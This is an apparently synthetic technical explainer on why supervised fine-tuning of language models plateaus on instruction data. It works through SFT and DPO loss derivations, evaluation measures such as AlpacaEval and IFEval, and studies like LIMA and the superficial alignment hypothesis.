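# Why supervised fine-tuning plateaus on instruction data, and what preference-based training adds afterwards

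## What are supervised fine-tuning and preference-based training?

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and preference-based training are two methods for turning a pretrained language model into an assistant that follows instructions. In SFT, developers train the model to reproduce example answers, while in preference-based training they use judgments of which of two answers is better. Developers usually run SFT first. This order became standard with InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues described InstructGPT in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022).

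Models are still trained in this order. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes an SFT stage followed by Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a preference method common in open recipes. The report's reason is that a pair contrasting a strong answer with a much weaker one can still provide a useful training signal after further imitation of the strong answers no longer does. This claim is as much about the two loss functions as about the data.

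### Pretraining and demonstrations

Both methods start from a pretrained model. In pretraining, developers train a neural network on a very large body of text, much of it from the web, to predict each token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens before it. The resulting base model continues text fluently but often does little else. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was" to the base version of Llama 3.1 405B. The model correctly continues with George W. Bush, but then runs on through governors, gambling legislation and facts about the calendar. It could produce the fact before any fine-tuning, but it did not give the short, complete reply a user would want.

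SFT supplies that form through demonstrations, each an instruction paired with one example answer. For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who wrote many of the answers for an SFT set of about 13,000 prompts. SFT sets have since grown much larger, and models now write most of the answers. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, lists about 2.27 million SFT examples for its 7-billion-parameter reasoning model.

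Write $x$ for the prompt, $y$ for the example answer with tokens $y_1,\dots,y_T$, and $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ for the probability that the model with parameters $\theta$ gives to that answer. The SFT loss is the negative log-probability of the answer, summed over its tokens and averaged over the dataset:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big]$$

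If an answer has three tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, its loss is 0.69 + 0.22 + 0.11, or about 1.02. Lambert points out that this is the pretraining loss applied to different text. In practice, developers also mask the prompt, so the model learns to produce answers rather than predict what users type, and they use a lower learning rate. For the earlier OLMo 2 models, the peak learning rate was $3\times10^{-4}$ in pretraining and $1\times10^{-5}$ in SFT.

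The SFT loss falls only when the model puts more probability on the exact tokens of the demonstration. It gives no credit for an equally good answer in different words and no particular penalty for a bad one. *Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (Gao, Song et al., 2024) writes the gradient of many training methods as a sum of $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$ terms, one per token, each with a coefficient that sets whether the update raises or lowers that token's probability, and how strongly. In plain SFT the coefficient is the same positive number for every token, so training reinforces a careless sentence in a demonstration as strongly as a careful one.

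### Preference pairs, Bradley-Terry and the reward model

A preference pair consists of one prompt $x$ and two answers, a chosen one $y_c$ and a rejected one $y_r$. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) observe in *Direct Preference Optimization* that people often find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to write an expert answer. Ranking several answers also yields many pairs at once. The InstructGPT labellers ranked four to nine answers per prompt, which gives 6 to 36 pairs.

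The labels are noisy. The labellers who produced the InstructGPT training data agreed with one another about 73% of the time. So a method that learns from pairs needs a model of preference with some room for disagreement, and most of the literature uses the Bradley-Terry model. It assumes that each answer has a hidden score $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of a judge picking one answer over another depends only on the difference in scores:

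$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma(r_1-r_2), \qquad r_i=r(x,y_i), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73%, and a lead of three raises it to 95%. Adding the same constant to both scores leaves these probabilities unchanged, which matters for the derivation of DPO. The model is a simplification because it gives each answer a single score, so it cannot represent a group of judges who on the whole favour A over B, B over C and C over A.

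A reward model is a neural network that estimates these scores. Developers usually take a language model, replace its output layer with one that produces a single number, and train it to make the observed choices as probable as possible. The loss for each pair is $-\log\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_c)-r_\phi(x,y_r)\big)$, where $\phi$ denotes the reward model's parameters.

### The KL-regularised objective and its solution

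With a reward model in hand, the obvious next step is to train the language model to produce answers with high reward. Pushed without limit, this fails, because the reward model is reliable only on answers like those it was fitted to. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from a frozen copy of the starting model, the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

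The KL divergence $\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}$ is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over answers sampled from $\pi$. It is zero when the two distributions match and positive otherwise. The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes divergence from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

This problem has an exact solution. Put the KL term inside the expectation, divide by $-\beta$, and the task becomes to minimise the average of $\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} - \frac{1}{\beta}r(x,y)$. Since $\frac{1}{\beta}r$ equals $\log e^{r/\beta}$, the whole expression is the log of $\pi$ divided by $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$. That denominator does not sum to one over all answers, so divide it by its total, $Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. What remains to be minimised is the KL divergence between $\pi$ and the normalised distribution, minus $\log Z(x)$,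 which does not depend on $\pi$. The minimum comes when the divergence is zero:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

The best policy is thus the reference model with its probabilities reweighted by reward. For example, suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, with reference probabilities of 90% and 10% and rewards of 0 and 1 respectively. The better answer rises from 10% to 12% with $\beta=5$, to 23% with $\beta=1$, and to 94% with $\beta=0.2$. An answer with zero probability under the reference model stays at zero whatever its reward. In this idealised setting, preference training redistributes probability among answers that the starting model could already produce.

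Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ for a real model, because it is a sum over every possible answer. The InstructGPT team instead used reinforcement learning to approach the optimum. They repeatedly sampled answers from the language model, scored them with the reward model, and updated the language model's parameters with an algorithm called PPO.

### Direct Preference Optimization

Rafailov and colleagues found a way round both the sampling and the separate reward model. They took the formula for $\pi^*$ and solved it for the reward. Define the log-ratio of an answer under a model as $\ell=\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$: the log of the probability that the model gives to the answer, divided by the probability that the reference model gives to it. With $\ell^*$ for the log-ratio under the optimal policy, the reward is

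$$r(x,y)=\beta\,\ell^*(x,y)+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The awkward term $\beta\log Z(x)$ depends on the prompt alone. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference in reward between two answers to the same prompt, so the term cancels. The probability of the observed choice now contains nothing but the optimal policy and the reference model. Put the trainable model $\pi_\theta$, with its log-ratio $\ell_\theta$, in place of $\pi^*$, take the negative log-likelihood of the choices in the data, and the result is the DPO loss:

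$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_c,y_r)}\Big[\log\sigma(u)\Big],\qquad u=\beta\,\big(\ell_\theta(x,y_c)-\ell_\theta(x,y_r)\big)$$

To get the gradient, use the fact that the derivative of $\log\sigma(u)$ is $1-\sigma(u)$, which equals $\sigma(-u)$. The reference model is frozen and contributes nothing. With $g_c$ and $g_r$ for the gradients of $\log\pi_\theta$ on the chosen and the rejected answer, the result is

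$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\,w\,(g_c-g_r)\Big],\qquad w=\sigma(-u)$$

The first term in the brackets is the SFT gradient on the chosen answer. If the second term were removed and $w$ were constant, DPO would only imitate the chosen answers. DPO adds a term that pushes down the probability of the rejected answer and a weight $w$ that varies from pair to pair.

At the first training step, the trainable model is a copy of the reference model, so both probability ratios are 1 and both log-ratios are zero. Then $u=0$, $\sigma(0)=\tfrac12$, and the loss is $-\ln\tfrac12=\ln 2\approx 0.693$. The weight $w$ is $\tfrac12$, so with $\beta=0.1$, a common choice, the multiplier $\beta w$ on each pair is 0.05. These values are the same for every pair, easy or hard.

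They separate as training goes on. Suppose that after some steps the log-probability of a chosen answer has risen by 2 and that of the rejected one has fallen by 3. With $\beta=0.1$ this gives $u=0.5$, a loss of 0.47 and a weight of 0.38, so the pair now has less effect on each update. A pair that has moved equally far in the wrong direction has a weight of 0.62. Rafailov and colleagues report that the language model could degenerate when they left out this weighting.

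The same $u=0.5$ would result if the chosen answer had fallen by 1 and the rejected one by 6. The loss depends only on the gap, so it can decrease while the chosen answer becomes less likely. Lambert's *Lecture 6* shows this in a DPO run on a one-billion-parameter Olmo model, where the gap widens but the log-probability of the chosen answers can still drift down. The same drift would increase the SFT loss on those answers.

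DPO needs a sensible reference model. Rafailov and colleagues use the SFT model when they have one, and otherwise first fit a model to the chosen answers. Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025) found in *Balancing the Budget* that skipping SFT altogether works poorly on some tasks, especially mathematics.

Preference data are on-policy if developers sample the answers in each pair from the model being trained, and off-policy if the answers come from any other source. Gao and colleagues stress that this choice of data is separate from the choice of algorithm, and that DPO can use either kind. After preference training, many current recipes add reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which the model generates answers and receives a reward when they pass an automatic check, such as whether the final number in a mathematics problem is correct. The Olmo 3 reasoning models go through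 SFT, DPO and RLVR in that order.

### Measures of progress

A win rate is the share of comparisons in which a judge picks one model's answer over another's. For InstructGPT, the hired labellers compared its answers with those of the 175-billion-parameter SFT model. A win rate depends on both the judge and the opposing model, so figures from different set-ups are not comparable.

AlpacaEval 2 automates the procedure. It compares the tested model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model, GPT-4 Turbo. A judge, also based on GPT-4 Turbo, gives the probability that the tested model's answer is better. The score is the average of these probabilities, so 50% means parity. Such judges favour long answers. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) corrects for this by fitting a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts, with one term for the model,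 one for the difference in length and one for the difficulty of the instruction. Setting the length term to zero then gives an estimate of the win rate if both answers were equally long. Prompting the baseline model to be concise or detailed moved its raw score between 22.9% and 64.3%, but its length-controlled score only between 41.9% and 51.6%. The correction also raises the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between anonymous models, from 0.94 to 0.98.

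IFEval uses short programs instead of a judge to check whether a model followed instructions. In *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) wrote 541 prompts around 25 types of checkable instruction, such as a minimum number of words, a required keyword or a ban on commas. They report the share of individual instructions followed and the share of prompts in which the model followed every instruction. Each figure has a strict version and a loose one, which allows surface differences such as an introductory line or asterisks for bold type. IFEval measures exact compliance, so an answer can pass every check and still be dull or false.

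Accuracy benchmarks count correct answers. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of 8,500 school math problems, with 7,500 for training and 1,000 for testing. Only the final number in each answer is scored. Many studies of SFT still use GSM8K, but the Olmo 3 evaluation suite for chat models replaces it with harder tests, including MATH and the AIME competition problems.

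These measures can move in opposite directions within one training run, as the scores of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 reasoning model show.

| Stage | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | IFEval | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 69.1 | 83.9 | 95.6 |
| After DPO | 78.6 | 80.6 | 95.9 |
| After RLVR | 74.2 | 89.0 | 96.1 |
| After longer RLVR (version 3.1) | 69.1 | 93.8 | 96.2 |

DPO raised the win rate by more than nine points and lowered IFEval by about three. RLVR then lowered the win rate and raised IFEval, and the longer run returned the win rate to its level after SFT. MATH hardly changed, with little room left to improve above 95%. The changes in win rate and IFEval are well beyond noise. *Olmo 3* gives the typical standard deviation between repeated evaluations as 1.2 points for AlpacaEval, 0.9 for IFEval and 0.25 for MATH, so a one-point rise in win rate would be weak evidence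 of a real improvement.

### Three meanings of "more SFT"

A plateau is the point after which more SFT brings little or no gain on a given measure. "More SFT" can mean more passes over the same demonstrations, more demonstrations of the same kind, or demonstrations from a new source, so any claim of a plateau needs to specify which is meant.

Supervised fine-tuning can keep improving a model long after its loss on held-out data starts to rise. Ouyang and colleagues trained their SFT models for 16 epochs, or passes over the data. The loss on held-out demonstrations began to worsen after the first epoch, but further epochs improved both the reward model's scores and the ratings from human labellers. Cobbe and colleagues trained a 6-billion-parameter model on GSM8K for 100 epochs. Test loss soon worsened, while accuracy with a single attempt kept rising. But the share of problems solved at least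 once in 100 attempts peaked within the first few epochs and then fell sharply. They attribute this fall to overconfidence, with the model covering fewer of the possible solutions after seeing the same ones many times. The best point to stop training therefore depends on whether the measure is loss, success in one attempt or success in any of 100.

More demonstrations of the same kind tend to bring smaller and smaller gains, though the gains don't stop entirely. Lambert puts the useful scale for a general assistant at around a million prompts, and says that further scaling can still help but that returns diminish quickly. Raghavendra and colleagues cite earlier work in which improvement from added SFT data followed a power law. Under a power law, each halving of error requires multiplying the data by the same factor. If error fell with the fourth root of the number of examples, for instance,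 that factor would be 16. The curve never becomes completely flat, but a plot of the last few thousand examples on a linear axis will look flat.

The benefit of more instruction data also depends on the benchmark. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) compares training on a full instruction set with training on smaller, selected parts of it. Models trained on the selected parts did better on benchmarks of knowledge and answer quality, which suggests that much of the remaining data did not help on those benchmarks. On IFEval, however, models trained on the full set consistently did better.

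The effects of demonstrations from a new source are the hardest to predict, because they change what the model imitates as well as how much. While choosing their SFT mixture, the Olmo 3 team started from 100,000 reasoning examples and added up to 100,000 from one other source at a time. Adding examples of precise instruction following raised IFEval from 35.7 to 70.4, left MATH at about 74.5, and lowered the score on a coding test from 35.4 to 25.0. After the team had trained the full SFT model, further SFT on reasoning traces from a different model, Qwen3 32B, made it worse.

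## Does supervised fine-tuning really stop improving, and on which measures?

More demonstrations usually keep improving a model on tasks such as mathematics, though each gain takes more data than the last. Ratings of open-ended answers and scores on general knowledge tests can level off much sooner, in some studies after about a thousand demonstrations.

### The early case for a plateau

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) makes the best-known case that a small set of demonstrations is enough. The researchers fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 demonstrations, with no preference training. They took 750 of these from community sites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow and wrote most of the rest themselves, keeping the prompts varied and the style of the answers uniform. Crowd workers then compared the model's answers with other models' answers on 300 prompts. The workers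 tended to prefer LIMA to a version of the same base model trained on 52,000 examples. They rated LIMA's answer at least as good as that of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback, in 65% of cases, and at least as good as GPT-4's in 43%.

From this, the LIMA paper argued for the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that alignment only teaches it which of the formats it already knows to use with people. If so, a few examples should be enough to bring out a skill. One test of this used conversation. The LIMA model, trained only on single exchanges, failed to follow the prompt within three turns in 6 of 10 test conversations. Adding 30 dialogues to the training data raised the share of excellent replies from 45.2% to 76.1%.

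The direct evidence for a plateau comes from a smaller experiment, in which Zhou and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on larger and larger samples from Stack Exchange and asked ChatGPT to grade its answers for helpfulness from 1 to 6. The grade stayed roughly the same with sixteen times as much data, although filtering the data for quality raised it by half a point. On this scale, a 5 describes a very helpful but poorly organised answer, and a 6 requires headings, bullet points or numbered lists. None of the six descriptions includes correctness, so a model that had learned the format and was now getting more facts right could easily have stayed on the same grade.

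In InstructGPT, which is also sometimes cited as evidence of early saturation, only the held-out loss stopped improving early, and Ouyang and colleagues chose their final SFT model by its reward-model score instead. Zhou and colleagues also saw loss and quality diverge in LIMA. As the model got worse at predicting held-out Stack Exchange answers, ChatGPT gave the model's own answers higher grades, and the researchers picked a checkpoint by hand from between the fifth and tenth epochs.

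Ouyang and colleagues also ran a comparison that separates the effect of the number of examples from the effect of their type. They fine-tuned one copy of GPT-3 on FLAN and another on T0, two collections of standard language-processing tasks rewritten as instructions, using about a million examples from each. On prompts from OpenAI's customers, both models did worse than the SFT model, which was trained on about 13,000 demonstrations. They did about as well as GPT-3 with a well-chosen prompt and no fine-tuning.

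### Why slow growth looks like a plateau

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, tested the hypothesis on tasks with checkable answers. They fine-tuned base models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families on one task at a time: the school problems of GSM8K, questions that require combining two facts, coding, and instruction following. The training sets ran from 100 examples up to 10,000 where the data allowed. Accuracy $P$ grew with the number of examples $D$ roughly as a power law:

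$$P = a\,D^{1/b}$$

This law describes rising accuracy, so it differs slightly from the more familiar kind in which error falls by a constant factor.

If $b=5$, doubling the data multiplies the score by $2^{1/5}$, or about 1.15, and doubling the score takes $2^5$, or 32, times the data. A model that scores 20% after 100 examples will score 23% after 200, 40% after 3,200 and 80% only after 102,400. The second hundred examples add three points, but a hundred more on top of 3,200 add only a quarter of a point. That is about the run-to-run noise that the Olmo 3 team measured on MATH and well below the noise on IFEval.

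The fitted values of $b$ vary a great deal between tasks. The last two columns below follow from them by the same arithmetic.

| Model and task | $b$ | Gain in score from doubling the data | Data needed to double the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, mathematics | 4.97 | 15% | 31 times |
| Llama 3 8B, mathematics | 7.66 | 9% | about 200 times |
| Llama 3 8B, instruction following (Conifer data) | 11.90 | 6% | about 3,800 times |
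| Llama 3 8B, coding | 23.43 | 3% | about 11 million times |

The last row shows a plateau for most practical purposes. On the fitted curve, coding accuracy rises from about 36% with 1,000 examples to 40% with 10,000.

Each power-law curve is fitted to only a handful of dataset sizes, so a logarithm might fit about as well. The power law also can't hold indefinitely, because the Llama 3 curve for mathematics would pass 100% at around 280,000 examples. That curve has to bend somewhere beyond the 7,500 examples in the GSM8K training set. The growth doesn't seem to come from the models having seen the GSM8K test questions in pretraining, since Llama 3 8B showed a similar trend on GSM1k, a private set of comparable problems.

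Other work allows for a real limit. In *Data Mixing Optimization for Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2025), held-out loss follows a power law plus a constant, $L(D) = C\,D^{-\beta} + E$. The loss falls quickly at first, then flattens towards $E$, the loss that remains however much data of that kind a developer adds. Given the results from InstructGPT and LIMA, though, a floor in the loss is poor evidence of a limit on answer quality.

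To find out what the extra examples were teaching, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx collected the wrong answers of Llama 3 models at four stages: with no fine-tuning, after 100 examples, after 1,000 and after the full training set. GPT-4o then checked each answer separately for format errors, reasoning errors and, in mathematics, calculation errors. Format errors levelled off at about 100 examples, while reasoning and calculation errors kept falling. The correlations are less convincing than these counts, because they rest on only four stages and because the total number of mistakes in mathematics correlated almost as strongly with format errors ($r^2 = 0.93$) as with reasoning errors ($r^2 = 0.98$).

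The hypothesis seems right about style, at least on these tasks, but too strong about capabilities. A result on new knowledge also counts against it. The same team fine-tuned two versions of Llama 3 8B on 100 news events from after its pretraining data ended, then asked questions that required combining an event with another fact. The base model answered 37% correctly. A version that had first gone through SFT on multi-step questions, none about recent events, answered 55% correctly. The earlier SFT had taught the model something about how to use new facts, as well as how to present them.

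### How the verdict changes with the measure

In another experiment by Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx, GPT-4o strongly preferred the answers of the less accurate model. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B separately on the 1,000 LIMA examples and on 1,000 examples from GSM8K. On the GSM8K test, the LIMA model solved 14.7% of the problems and the mathematics model 46.5%. GPT-4o preferred the LIMA model's answer in 84.4% of cases and the mathematics model's in 0.24%, and the rest were ties. The comparison prompt, reused from LIMA, gave GPT-4o the question and both answers but no solution. The mathematics model had learned GSM8K's terse format of sub-questions and sums, while the LIMA model wrote like a chatbot.

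On the questions that combine two facts, the judge's preference did match accuracy. The task-specific model was again more accurate, by 36% to 21%, and GPT-4o preferred it by 57% to 20%. A win rate may therefore reflect a large accuracy gain on one task but not on another, so a flat win rate is hard to interpret without a second measure.

Jha, Havens and colleagues (2023), in *LIMIT*, set out to compare the two kinds of measure. They fine-tuned MPT-7B and MPT-30B, two open models from MosaicML, on the LIMA data and on larger collections called Instruct, which contain 56,000 to 59,000 mostly short question-and-answer examples. They scored the results on 34 standard benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and reading, and also had GPT-4 compare answers to the LIMA test prompts. The Instruct data gave better benchmark scores than the LIMA data, but those scores plateaued very early. A random subset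 of 5,000 examples for the smaller model, or 1,000 for the larger one, gave scores as good as the whole collection.

The additional 55,200 Instruct examples made no difference on the benchmarks, but they nearly doubled the win rate in GPT-4's comparisons. Against the 30-billion-parameter LIMA model, the Instruct model's win rate rose from 20.5% with 1,000 examples to 39.3% with all 56,200. For the model with fewer parameters, the full set raised the win rate only from 40.9% to 45.3%.

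This is the reverse of the GSM8K comparison, where accuracy showed a difference that the judge did not detect. Together, the two results make a general rule such as "style saturates and skill does not" hard to defend. Accuracy may have missed the difference here partly because many of the benchmarks test facts the base model has already learned, so fine-tuning has little to add once the model has learned how to answer. Jha and colleagues acknowledge as weaknesses that they trained each model only once, did not let the judge declare ties, and did not check whether GPT-4 was simply rewarding longer answers. They also found that it was unnecessary to choose between the datasets, since a model trained on a mixture of LIMA and a small Instruct subset came close to the best benchmark scores and did well with the judge.

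In some papers, "plateau" means slow growth. For *How Abilities in Large Language Models are Affected by Supervised Fine-tuning*, Dong, Yuan and colleagues (2023) trained LLaMA models of 7 to 33 billion parameters on three datasets, using amounts from 1/256 of the data to all of it. They measured general abilities with MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions graded by a language model. In the abstract, they report that these abilities plateau at roughly a thousand samples, but in the results section, they report that scores kept rising almost without interruption, though slowly after about 1,500 conversations. Mathematics improved with more data at every model size. Coding was erratic in the two smaller models, but in the largest it rose steadily each time the amount of data was multiplied.

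In small studies, the same slow growth can look like saturation. In *SFT-TA* (2025), which applies fine-tuned agents to finding themes in qualitative text, the win rate rose most between 100 and 300 examples and changed little from there to 900. *SFT-TA* concludes that about 300 examples are enough, which may well be true for its purposes. But under a power law with $b=10$, tripling the data would raise a score by only 12%, and variation between runs can easily hide a difference of that size.

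### Larger sets of reasoning demonstrations

Many recent demonstrations contain a long chain of reasoning written by a stronger model, and developers train on far more of them than LIMA used. In *Climbing the Ladder of Reasoning*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025) examined what such data adds at different levels of difficulty. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on traces from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 and tested it on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, sorted into four tiers of difficulty. To cover larger datasets, they included two public models, OpenThinker and OpenThinker2, which other developers had trained from the same starting model on about 114,000 and a million examples. The table gives average percentage accuracy over repeated attempts. It does not list the four easy problems as a separate tier, but the total includes them.

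| Training examples | Medium (10 problems) | Hard (12) | Extremely hard (4) | All 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.8 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 14.6 |
| 100 | 8.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 8.3 |
| 500 | 82.5 | 11.5 | 0.0 | 45.0 |
| 1,000 | 93.4 | 28.4 | 0.8 | 55.7 |
| 5,000 | 91.3 | 47.9 | 0.0 | 62.9 |
| 20,000 | 93.8 | 49.0 | 0.0 | 63.8 |
| 114,000 (OpenThinker) | 95.0 | 47.9 | 0.0 | 64.2 |
| 1 million (OpenThinker2) | 97.5 | 64.6 | 0.0 | 71.7 |

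Nearly all the improvement on the medium problems came within the first 1,000 examples, but improvement on the hard ones continued. Sun and colleagues describe that trend as logarithmic, with a ceiling at about 65%, and attribute the slower growth to the number of steps involved. If a solution has five steps and the model gets each one right 90% of the time, it solves the whole problem 59% of the time. Raising the reliability of each step to 95% raises the success rate to 77%. A model that can do every step of a hard problem may therefore still fail often, and more data can keep improving its results long after it solves shorter problems reliably.

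The sharp differences between tiers partly result from how the team defined them. They counted a problem as medium if models with little SFT already solved it more than half the time, and as extremely hard if every model they tried scored below 10%. This made early saturation on medium problems and near-zero scores on extremely hard ones likely from the start. The 65% ceiling on hard problems is also uncertain, because it depends on one model at the end of the range. Scores on these problems barely moved between 5,000 and 114,000 examples, and those results alone might have suggested a ceiling of 50%. The tier has only twelve problems, so each is worth more than eight percentage points. QwQ-32B, a model trained with reinforcement learning that Sun and colleagues place above the ceiling, scored 70.8%, less than one problem ahead of OpenThinker2.

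In *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1*, Liu, Yang and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on each of seven SFT datasets, ranging from 36,000 to 2.2 million examples. Scores on mathematics and coding benchmarks kept rising as the datasets grew. Adding new prompts helped more than adding answers to the same prompts, which suggests that developers who only collect more answers will see diminishing returns sooner. *Accelerate Scaling of LLM Finetuning via Quantifying the Coverage and Depth* (2025) describes a method for selecting informative examples from a pool of three million, which still scaled well at half a million selected examples.

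### Repeated passes over the same demonstrations

Repeating demonstrations of long reasoning can help more than adding new ones. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) fixed the number of parameter updates at 51,200 and varied the number of distinct examples and passes over them. After one pass over 51,200 examples, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model averaged 17.2% on two years of AIME problems and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. After 32 passes over 1,600 of those examples, it averaged 38.8%. They had tuned the learning rate for the single pass, so the comparison, if anything, favoured that setting.

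Here accuracy clearly plateaued at about the point where the model could predict nearly every token of its training data, so near-perfect prediction served as a warning sign. Olmo 3 reached this point after 16 to 32 passes, and its accuracy then stayed between 38% and 39% through 128 passes. The smaller Qwen3 4B peaked at 29.1% after eight passes and fell to 12.4% by 128 instead of leveling off.

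Much of the gain from repetition may come from the model learning to finish its answers. After one pass, the Olmo model finished only 24% of its answers within the 30,000-token limit, compared with about 89% after 32 passes. An answer that runs into the limit usually has no final result to score. This may also explain why the share of problems solved in at least one of several attempts rose from 40.1% to 73.7%, whereas Cobbe and colleagues found that the share of GSM8K problems solved in at least one of 100 attempts fell with repetition. Kopiczko and colleagues leave the cause as an open problem. Liu and colleagues saw a similar pattern with far more data. Scores rose through the fifth epoch and were flat between the fifth and the sixth, whichever SFT mixture they used.

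Short runs can also mislead, because performance may fall before it rises. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B-Base on about 20,000 mathematics solutions and tested it on other subjects as well. Its IFEval score fell from 64.2% before training to 59.8% after one pass over the data. Another run, with the same number of updates but larger batches, made eight passes and reached 68.9%. The one-pass result alone would suggest that mathematics training harms instruction following. During the longer run, scores on several benchmarks dipped early and later rose above the base model's. Answers tended to be longest when scores were lowest.

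Ren and colleagues also looked for the point at which longer training does damage. Training for sixteen epochs with a declining learning rate did no general harm. When they doubled the learning rate and held it constant, scores fell on most benchmarks, including mathematics. They stress that the recovery also depends on good data and a capable base model, and weaker models gained little or got worse. These results come from training on long reasoning traces, which are harder to fit than short chat answers, so the best number of epochs may not be the same for chat data.

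### A new definition of the superficial alignment hypothesis

Part of the disagreement about early saturation comes from the hypothesis itself, which never defined "knowledge" or "capabilities". Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replaced those words with a quantity. They define the complexity of a task as the length of the shortest program that reaches a chosen score on it. For a task $T$, a target score $\delta$ and a model with weights $\theta$,

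$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_{P}\,\{\,\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\,\}$$

where $P_\theta$ is a program $P$ that can use the model. The hypothesis then becomes the claim that many useful tasks which would otherwise need a very long program need only a short one once a pretrained model is available.

No procedure can compute this minimum in general, so the team built working programs and measured their length, which gives an upper limit on the true complexity. Some programs contained a compressed prompt, some contained compressed training examples for fine-tuning the model before it answered, and others contained small sets of additional weights. The measured length excluded standard software libraries. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, was enough to bring the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model to 72.2% on GSM8K. Reaching 78.4% took a program of about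 1.2 million bits, roughly 275 times as long.

On this account, the findings of LIMA and of Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx are compatible. A little information can unlock most of a model's performance on a task, while very high scores may still need much more. Vergara-Browne and colleagues make this point in reply to the earlier criticism, and say it is why they included the target score in the definition. But with the target score included, the hypothesis no longer predicts when further training will stop helping. Because they set no threshold for a short program or a high score, it is also hard to say what result would refute the hypothesis.

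The program length at which accuracy levels off also depends heavily on the model. For the pretrained SmolLM3, which has 3 billion parameters, accuracy on GSM8K levelled off only with programs of about $5\times10^{10}$ bits, or 6 gigabytes. For the post-trained version, programs longer than about 10,000 bits improved accuracy little, though the post-training data had included the GSM8K training set.

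## What in the imitation objective limits further progress?

Once a model matches its demonstrations perfectly, the SFT loss gives it nothing more to learn from demonstrations of the same kind, even if many of them are poor. This explains a plateau only when the model is already about as good as its demonstrators. When the model is still well below that level, other features of the loss may slow progress. The loss has no term for answers to avoid, gives important tokens no more weight than trivial ones, and trains the model to continue other authors' text instead of its own.

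### The imitation optimum

Let $p_D(y\mid x)$ be the distribution of demonstrators' answers to a prompt $x$, with careful and careless authors mixed together. The expected SFT loss on that prompt splits into two parts:

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_D}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big] = H(p_D) + \mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}\big(p_D\,\|\,\pi_\theta\big)$$

The entropy $H(p_D)$ measures how varied the demonstrations are, and training cannot change it. The loss is therefore lowest when the KL divergence is zero, that is, when the model gives every answer, good or bad, exactly as often as the demonstrators did.

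Suppose demonstrators give a good answer (quality 1) 50% of the time, a mediocre one (0.5) 40% of the time and a bad one (0) 10% of the time. A perfect imitator has an average quality of $0.5\times1+0.4\times0.5+0.1\times0=0.70$. A million more answers from the same people would give a more precise estimate of the three percentages but would not change them.

Preference-based training instead targets the KL-regularised optimum, which multiplies each probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales them to sum to 1. With quality as the reward and $\beta=0.5$, the three factors are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and the probabilities become about 76%, 22% and 2%. Average quality rises to 0.87. This better model has a higher SFT loss than the perfect imitator (1.13 against 0.94), so further SFT on the original data would pull its average quality back towards 0.70.

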